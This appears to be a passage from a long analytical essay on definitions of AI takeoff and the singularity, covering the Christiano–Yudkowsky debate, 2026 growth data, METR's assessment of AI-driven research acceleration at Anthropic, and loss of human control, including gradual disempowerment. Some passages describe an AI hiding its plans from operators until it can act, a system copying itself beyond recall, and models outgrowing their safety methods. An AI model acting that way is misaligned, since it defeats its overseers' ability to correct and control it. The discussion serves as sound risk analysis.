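Christiano replied with the case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year and human output stays at 100. The first year in which total output doubles is the one when AI output rises from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1 to 100, so the total rose from 101 to 200, just short of a doubling. If human output also grows 3 percent a year, the total grows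 about 2.2-fold over those four years, which makes the takeoff slow.

The result is sensitive to how fast AI output grows. If it is multiplied by $k$ every year, and human output stays the same, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is $1/(k-2)$ times human output:

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins (human output = 100) | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
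|---|---|---|
| ×2.5 | 200 | ×2.85 |
| ×3 | 100 | ×1.98 |
| ×4 | 50 | ×1.50 |
| ×10 | 12.5 | ×1.12 |

The objection therefore holds for an AI sector that grows fourfold or tenfold every year, but not for one that grows 2.5-fold. The sector grows smoothly in every row of the table. If it only doubles each year, total output never quite doubles in a year, so the rule gives no result.

Christiano thought that AI output was growing more than threefold a year, and he raised his probability of a fast takeoff under his own rule from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Almost all of the increase was on paths close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff. He still saw reasons to expect a slower takeoff than this simple model implies. People and AI produce more together than separately, so AI can add a good deal to output while its own share is small. The critic he was answering thought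 this effect was too weak to matter, which explains a large part of their disagreement.

The way statisticians add up output can also hide progress. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI can make cheaper, and they keep buying everything in the same proportions. If AI makes that half ten times cheaper, the cost of the whole basket falls from 100 to 55, and the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, the cost falls to just over 50, and the same income buys almost twice as much. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do barely changes the total, because the other half of the basket now accounts for nearly all the cost.

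### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky rejects the rule's assumption about how economic growth would change in a fast takeoff. The 2018 essay describes believers in a fast takeoff as expecting growth to leap from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent. When he and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he did not expect this. His main forecast was that growth would stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

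This future is a fast takeoff only if an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as adding to world output. Yudkowsky was willing to assume this for the sake of argument, and he then thought it obvious that no four-year doubling of output would come first. Under the ordinary meaning of output, production stops, so the rule does not apply.

One of his two main reasons for expecting normal growth until the end was that regulation and habit keep GDP close to its trend. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time went on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. But an AI that could build its own advanced machinery would not need anyone's permission.

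Yudkowsky's other reason is that a system with 95 percent of the technology may not have even 10 percent of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, but they cannot travel even a tenth of the way to the Moon. An AI has reason to wait while it can hide only 95 percent of its plans from its operators, and reason to act once it can hide them all, even if that takes only two more hours of progress. Yudkowsky accepts that some part of the process will always be continuous, but argues that threshold effects like this can make the consequences abrupt.

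Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument much as AI Impacts did, by saying that evolution was not selecting for such abilities. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so he expected them to find valuable work for the weaker systems along the way. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still shows that a small change in design can produce a much more general mind, and that developers might find such a change before weaker systems had spread through the economy.

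Christiano and Yudkowsky have both been partly right so far. Companies have found a great deal of use for systems well short of superintelligence, as Christiano expected, and are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in building more. But world output has stayed on its old trend, as Yudkowsky expected. Neither observation settles what will happen as AI nears superintelligence, which is where they disagree most.

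### What these definitions say about 2026

American growth has picked up but remains within its usual range. The official estimate, in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), is that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September, up from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (2026) reports a forecast of 2.9 percent for the next quarter, based on incoming data. Growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947.

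Spending on AI equipment rose 37.4 percent in the third quarter, according to *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that the United States imports much of this equipment, so the net contribution to GDP was more modest. The first official estimate put GDP growth at 3.4 percent, and most of the improvement over the previous quarter came from goods that companies had produced but not yet sold. Building data centers also raises output whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive.

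Economists disagree about whether AI has started to raise productivity. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's view that a productivity takeoff was now visible. Revised figures had cut the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing, so each worker must have produced more. The economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* supports Slok's caution. Companies also raise output per hour when they shed surplus staff after a downturn, even without new technology. Capital investment had slowed too, which does not fit well with a boom driven by technology. Brynjolfsson's lab still rated labor productivity as neutral in July.

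No takeoff has happened under any definition based on total output. World output is growing at 3.1 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so Hanson's next growth mode has not arrived, although its beginnings could be hidden in the total. That growth rate is also less than a sixth of Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold. Davidson's takeoff could already be under way, since it depends on what AI can do, and Baumann's could be too, if autonomous systems are taking over work that people used to do.

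Under Christiano's rule, takeoff could still be slow or fast, but there may be little time left for a slow one. If the IMF's growth forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, world output would have to grow by about 37 percent in both 2028 and 2029 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of the decade. Someone who expects superintelligence before then, and expects it to double output within a year, should therefore predict a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, even if AI improves smoothly.

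## Takeoff defined by the pace of AI research

If AI greatly speeds up its own development, the change should be visible inside AI companies well before it affects world output. Several companies and forecasters therefore define the transition by how much AI speeds up its own improvement.

### Thresholds for a faster pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to what its models can do, includes a threshold of this kind called "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version in force since July 2026 as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating that research, rather than faster growth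 in computing power or other inputs.

The word "fastest" rules out a slow year as the baseline, and "plausible" sets a low standard of proof for the cause. It is less clear whether AI must account for the whole doubling. If the pace doubles and AI causes four fifths of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace only 1.8-fold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognize either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or by the pace of progress. To meet the second test, an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model would have to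 take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and OpenAI would have to sustain that pace for several months. The wording may have changed since, because OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In November, OpenAI still tested its newest models for the High level, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

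*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, measures the pace of AI research with a "progress multiplier". If the multiplier is 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier doesn't include progress from growth in computing power. In the accompanying forecasts, it is about 5 when AI can do all the coding and about 25 when AI can do all the research.

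The same group also defines milestones by a hypothetical choice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To forecast when it will arrive, they estimate the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, subtract one, and extrapolate the doubling time of the remainder. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI has a gain of 0.5, and three doublings of that gain would make the engineer five times as fast.

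None of these thresholds requires a jump. A company can reach twice or five times its old pace by speeding up a little every month, and an AI can become a better choice than human engineers through many small improvements.

Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace of progress with the past pace, while the progress multiplier compares the pace with AI's help to the pace without it at the same moment. Suppose research becomes twice as hard over two years while AI makes researchers twice as productive. The multiplier would be 2, but Anthropic's threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before. Outsiders would see no acceleration even if AI were doing a large share of the research.

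### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether a company has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent about eleven weeks at the company, ending in late October, and together did about the work of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, the computing power used to train models, staffing and the use of AI. They didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

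Their main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They compared the score's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
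| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analyzed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or almost two years' worth in one year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

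METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case the later rise looks too steep and the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do.

The index also covers a narrow part of what AI can do, because it consists of tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of these tasks. In March another METR study, listed in METR's *Notes*, found that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard automated test. A model can therefore improve quickly on well-specified tasks without becoming useful at the same rate.

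Readers can't check the central conclusions. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, adds that Anthropic also redacted the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

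In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That is possible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions are a reason to be less confident in METR's conclusions, whether the redacted evidence supports them or not.

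The assessment had some other weaknesses. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But METR took no payment and is funded by donations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

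Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

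### A change of pace or a single jump?

Over a short period, a one-time jump can look like a change of pace. The recent trend in Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Anthropic would also have gained 29 points in the year if it had continued at the earlier rate and released one model 14 points better than expected. The two cases would differ only in the following year, when the gain would be 29 points again if the pace had changed and 15 if it had not.

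Mythos, a family of models above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest, is a candidate for such a model. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. He argues that this account fails once the unreleased models that METR plotted are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

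On that reading, Anthropic had both a jump and a change of pace, and its research sped up by less than METR's headline figure. The jump would still be small by historical standards. Even if one model had produced all of the year's extra progress, that progress would have equaled about eleven months at the earlier rate, far below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

A more serious objection is that coding agents may not have contributed much to the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short LessWrong posts begun in 2024, points out that the best scores on Epoch's public index also began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. The speed-up in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's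 models had a similar break in their trend about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic was simply late to get the same benefit.

This explanation fits the pattern across companies well, since each company sped up once and the industry as a whole didn't speed up fourfold. It also helps explain why METR's figure is lower when it includes all developers. Todd's revenue figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* show a similar effect. Combined revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026, although OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth rose because Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

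But METR's attribution to AI covers the pace in October 2026, not the start of the acceleration, and METR accepts that other factors probably played a part in late 2025. A new training method could have started the acceleration, and AI could have kept it going as the gains from the method ran out. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether this happened. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore makes the 80 percent figure less certain but doesn't show that it is wrong.

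### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra argues in four steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that.

The first assumption is that AI caused the doubling. The second is that capability depends on "effective compute", the product of training compute and the efficiency of the software that uses it. The growth rates of the two factors add up, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the acceleration. If $s$ is the share of earlier growth that came from software, doubling the total requires software to improve

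$$1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

times as fast as before. This is 3 if software provided half of the earlier growth, and 2.5 if it provided two thirds. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Next, Cotra assumes that finding better software takes both labor and computing power for experiments, and that the two matter equally. In the simplest such model, known as Cobb-Douglas, research output is

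$$Q = \sqrt{L \times E},$$

where $L$ is labor and $E$ is computing power for experiments. If $E$ stays on its old path, tripling the output takes nine times the labor. A two- to threefold speed-up in software therefore requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labor.

The last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard. A company that makes one doubling a year then has to multiply its research output by 1.5 each year to keep that pace, and a company that makes 2.5 doublings a year has to multiply it by 2.8. Human hiring hasn't sped up to match, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, AI would have to be speeding up labor about tenfold.

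A tenfold speedup means that researchers work ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would help less, because they would get in one another's way and some work has to happen in sequence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines AI as providing a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if a company would be equally happy to have no AI and instead have every technical employee get four hours of work done in each hour, whether writing code, thinking or sitting in meetings.

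The result is most sensitive to the third step. If software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, equal weights require about 6 times the labor. With a labor weight of 0.3, the requirement rises to 21 times, and with a weight of 0.7, it falls to less than 4 times. The first step matters less. If AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up rather than a twofold one, the same calculation gives roughly 4 to 6 before allowing for harder ideas.

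Direct evidence on the labor speed-up varies considerably. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which agrees with Cotra, but people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) infers from the same figure, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. For example, eight times as much code would double a researcher's output if code had a weight of one third in that output, since $8^{1/3} = 2$. When it discussed Mythos, Redwood Research thought even a fourfold acceleration very unlikely.

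The tenfold figure is therefore a reasonable inference from a doubled pace, but it is not a reliable measurement of how much AI helps researchers. It depends on METR's estimate being right and on a model whose weights nobody has measured well.

### Naam's objections

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than the tests suggest, that impressive gains in test scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing down.

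Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. He wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment, which weakens the point at least for Anthropic. His argument about the strength of the loop holds up better. Cotra's reasoning relies on the same diminishing returns, and a company can double its pace with a loop far too weak to keep the pace rising. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and better data are needed.

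### When the loop sustains itself

Some authors further require that, in an intelligence explosion, AI's improvement of AI be enough to keep progress accelerating without faster growth in anything else. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson propose a test for this in a 2025 Forethought paper on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion. They imagine that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Let $r$ be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1, because the gains outrun diminishing returns, and slows down if $r$ is below 1. This is the same test as whether $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ in Ord's growth equations.

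To see why, take an AI system whose research effort doubles each time its software doubles in efficiency, because the same chips can then do twice as much research. Each new doubling requires more total effort than the last by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, while the system works twice as fast. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

In a related Forethought paper of 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for $r$ from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, these values lead to very different futures:

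| $r$ | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | About 9,000 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | About 3 years |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | About 15 months |

Eth and Davidson concluded that the evidence on past software research suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Their range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, so it is too wide to support a firmer conclusion. If Naam's measure of strength is comparable to $r$, his estimate puts the loop between 0.1 and 0.2, below the whole range. The calculation also assumes that $r$ stays constant and that experiments and training runs don't slow the system down.

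*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) discusses an economic model of how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. For example, a tool that makes every researcher three times as fast accelerates research once, and progress then continues at the higher pace or slows again as ideas get harder to find.

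Davidson draws this distinction in responding to METR's assessment. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he says it strongly shifted his views toward AI soon automating all AI research, but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterward. He divides the loop into three stages:

1. A more capable AI provides more research labor.
2. More labor increases total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
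3. More research effort produces a more capable AI.

The evidence for the first stage became much stronger, because a moderate rise in the capability index seems to have brought a large rise in labor. The evidence for the third stage became a little stronger, because new training methods made progress easier than he expected. The second stage is the main uncertainty. AI seems to have doubled the pace even though computing power did not start growing correspondingly faster, which counts against the view that experiments tightly limit what labor can do.

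A variation on Cotra's model shows what this excludes. Suppose that research output is the harmonic mean of labor and computing power for experiments, so that the scarcer input holds back the other:

$$Q = \frac{2}{1/L + 1/E}.$$

If $E$ stays at 1, even infinite labor raises output only from 1 to 2. Labor alone then couldn't make software improve about 2.5 times as fast, which Cotra estimates is necessary. If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, experiments can't have been this tight a bottleneck. But a weaker bottleneck could allow a threefold or tenfold speed-up before preventing further gains, and Davidson considers this kind of bottleneck the most plausible.

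According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an imminent limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, and a year is short compared with the whole path to superintelligence. Some algorithms may also work only in much larger models, as Davidson points out, so software progress could slow if training compute stopped growing.

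Davidson expects progress to become two to three times as fast once AI automates AI research, even without a self-sustaining loop. That estimate may be too low if AI already accounts for most of a doubling in speed before automation is complete.

### Acceleration, takeoff and the situation in 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's results as a sign that takeoff is near. They calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80 percent of the increase METR measured. This acceleration is five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

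They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. One of their simplest methods assumes the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it still gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty about the model's settings. Full automation of AI research could therefore come without a self-sustaining loop. However, their new forecasts are not independent support for METR, because they name its assessment as the biggest single influence on the forecasts.

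The best way to distinguish a takeoff from an acceleration is by whether the speedup sustains itself. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the pace of AI progress, whether or not the pace keeps rising afterward. A takeoff in AI research requires the pace to keep rising because AI keeps improving AI, without faster growth in chips or human staff. A twofold or threefold rise that then levels off could still be dangerous, but calling it a takeoff would group it with a process that leads rapidly to superintelligence.

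| Criterion | Is it met in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's dramatic acceleration | Probably, at Anthropic |
| OpenAI's High level, in the 2025 wording | Probably, if AI helps OpenAI's researchers anywhere near as much as Cotra infers for Anthropic's |
| OpenAI's Critical level, in the 2025 wording | No public evidence that it is |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No, since AI still needs people for the most important parts of model training |
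| Self-sustaining loop | Not shown |

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how one reads its policy. Cotra thinks it already has, while Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 is not meaningfully different from two, and the policy requires only a plausible link to AI. But if AI has to account for the full doubling by itself, 1.7 is too low.

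Research could speed up over the next year without the loop sustaining itself, because each new task that companies hand over to AI can speed up research, and that source of acceleration ends once AI does everything. The pace after full automation is a clearer test. At the recent rate, Anthropic's models gain ten points on its index about every four months. If, after full automation, each further ten points takes less time than the last, while the supply of chips grows no faster than before, AI research will have taken off. If each ten points still takes four months or longer, the acceleration of 2026 will have raised the pace of research without starting a takeoff.

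## Human control and stability in the definitions

Few definitions of the singularity require humans to lose control, although many people who worry about a singularity fear that outcome. A common encyclopedia definition does require it, describing the singularity as a hypothetical event in which technological growth accelerates "beyond human control" and changes civilization in unpredictable ways. Under this definition, there would be no singularity if people kept control throughout, however capable the machines became.

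| Definition | Loss of human control |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedia wording | Part of the definition |
| Yudkowsky's foom | Part of the definition, at least for everyone outside the project |
| Vinge's superhuman minds | Predicted |
| Von Neumann's and Kurzweil's break in history | Left open |
| Good's and Chalmers's intelligence explosion | Left open |
| Bostrom's takeoff | Left open |
| Infinite growth in finite time | Left open |
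| Faster economic growth | Left open |
| Faster AI research | Left open, though companies use such thresholds to trigger safety precautions |

The entry for foom needs its qualification because a system's makers might still control it even if the rest of the world cannot. Everyone else would then lose control over events to a few people, who would have more of it than anyone has ever had.

### What escapes control

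The encyclopedia wording is also unclear about what people lose control of. Taken literally, the wording means the growth of technology, which nobody has ever controlled. No government in 1850 could have stopped the rest of the world from building railways. On this reading the condition already holds, so it adds nothing to the definition.

People could lose control of AI systems or of the direction of society, and either can happen without the other. If ten countries race to build better AI and none dares to slow down alone, no one controls the pace, even if every system does what its owner wants. A world authority might be able to halt all AI research and still be unable to recall one system that has copied itself onto computers around the world. A definition that includes loss of control therefore has to specify what people lose control of and which people lose it.

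### Good's proviso and Vinge's human era

Good's remark about the last invention people need to make includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Gizmodo points out that people who quote the remark almost always leave this condition out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, for example, ends its quotation just before the condition.

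Good describes the intelligence explosion one sentence earlier, without any such condition. For him, an explosion that escapes control is still an explosion, but people would then have a reason to make further inventions. He had also left the outcome open in his 1959 lecture, where he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

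His proviso also relies on the machine itself to explain how to control it. People would have to judge advice from something far more intelligent than they are, on a subject about which it might have a reason to mislead them. They could check some of the advice, much as a person can check a proof they could not have found. But a machine docile enough to give honest advice is already largely under control, so the proviso assumes much of the control it is meant to secure.

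Vinge sounds more definite in his 1993 prediction that "the human era will be ended". Yet he went on to ask whether events could be guided so that humanity might survive, so by the end of the human era he meant that humans would lose their dominant position, not that they would necessarily die out. This prediction is separate from his definition of the Singularity, which requires only that superhuman minds exist. If such minds appeared and faithfully carried out human instructions for centuries, the Singularity would have happened even though Vinge was wrong about the human era.

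### Should loss of control be part of the definition?

There is a good case for including human control in the definitions. Growth rates and test scores matter mostly because of their effects on people, and losing control of the future would matter more than almost anything else AI could do. Kokotajlo argues similarly about takeoff, preferring a definition that captures what people care about, even if it is hard to make precise, over an easily specified one that doesn't. A definition based on control would also prevent companies from announcing a singularity on the basis of good business results.

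A drawback of the encyclopedia wording is that it rules out a controlled singularity by definition, before anyone has examined any safety methods. Machines could become superintelligent in 2035 in two different worlds, with the same abilities and the same effect on output. If people could still correct the machines and switch them off in the first world but not in the second, only the second would count as having had a singularity.

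This would also distort arguments about evidence. A researcher who showed that humans were likely to keep control would seem to have shown that the singularity was unlikely, even if the research had no bearing on how capable AI would become. Nobody could say whether a singularity was under way without knowing whether humans had lost control, which may be much harder to observe than a rise in capability.

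The objections are stronger. The first side can get everything it wants by giving the loss of control its own name, as Kokotajlo already does with "point of no return". People can then ask how likely a singularity is to cause a point of no return, which is what they actually disagree about.

### Jumps with and without control

Whether control depends on a jump in capability is also easier to see once the two have separate names. Any combination is possible.

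People can keep control of a technology through a sudden jump in its capability. Nuclear weapons are the clearest jump in AI Impacts' study, and the American government did not lose control of its bombs in 1945, though a bomb has no aims of its own. If an AI company found a missing insight and its next model was twenty years ahead of the trend in mathematics, the company could still keep control by running the model on isolated computers, releasing only proofs that a separate program had checked, and keeping the ability to turn it off. A jump might also start from such a low level that even the improved system is not dangerous.

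Yudkowsky has in mind a jump in which people lose control. A company has tested its safety methods on a model that could not get around them, but the next model can. Ord lists such jumps among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because if each release is a much larger step than the last, society never gets to learn from the harm that AI of intermediate power would have done. He adds that a single system with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

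Most AI developers hope capability will rise smoothly while humans keep control. Because each model is only slightly better than the last, a monitoring method that starts to fail will fail only a little at first, giving developers time to replace it. Chalmers's ascent in 49 yearly steps of 10 percent could go this way, but only if developers stop to fix the problems they find.

Jumps in capability therefore make control harder to keep, because they remove chances to practice, but they do not determine whether people keep it. The most developed argument is for the remaining case, in which people lose control during a smooth rise in capability.

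### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any sudden advance in AI, and without AI systems plotting to take power. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their labor and thought.
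3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. If all of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to the point of being unable to feed themselves.

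The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and for over a century about 60 percent of output has gone to labor. Firms supply coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even dictators a reason to educate their people and keep them fairly content. Culture has a similar safeguard, since an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this dependence on humans because they have never seen a society without it.

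Humans can lose control to AI without anyone wanting it to happen. For example, a firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more dependent on AI.

The change could also look like prosperity for a long time. Suppose labor's share of income falls steadily from 60 percent to zero over 30 years, while the economy grows by 5 percent a year. After 15 years, workers' share has halved, but the economy has slightly more than doubled, so their total income is slightly higher than at the start. After 25 years, their income is more than 40 percent lower than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call the first stage relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but matter less and less. In the second, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy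 and food because AI-run businesses can pay more.

Their argument is weakest where it moves from economic to political influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet have a great deal of political power in most democracies. A defender can answer that those democracies still depend on other people's work, so the example doesn't show what happens when nobody's work is needed. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Several are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are strong when a state stops depending on its people's work may survive the change, but that is far from certain.

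Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. All of its feedback loops make matters worse, while people watch passively. Disruptive technology has led to organized opposition before, such as the Luddites' attacks on power looms in 1811 and 1812 and the destruction of threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organize. Jedlička also expects countries to fare differently. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States, so a single worldwide slide is unlikely.

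He is right that there is too little about conflict in the original account, and conflict makes a smooth slide less likely. But his examples are less reassuring than he suggests. He concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because the employer needs the strikers, and AI would remove that need. Resistance therefore has the best chance early on, when most people still have work to withhold, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see.

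Even a gradual loss of control may end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a loss as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, meaning that small disruptions weaken society until a critical event brings on a catastrophe. AI capability can rise smoothly throughout, even as society crosses this threshold.

Jedlička proposes a further definition, the "social singularity", in which society changes abruptly because people expect a technological singularity. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe the bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. A social singularity could happen without a jump in capability, and even if the expected AI never arrived. He does not specify how large the upheaval must be, so it is hard to tell a social singularity from an ordinary political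 crisis about AI.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In gradual disempowerment, no particular actor gains power. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is the opposite case, in which one company, government or AI system has a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. If a government has this advantage and its AI obeys it, humans are still in control, though perhaps only a few hundred of them.

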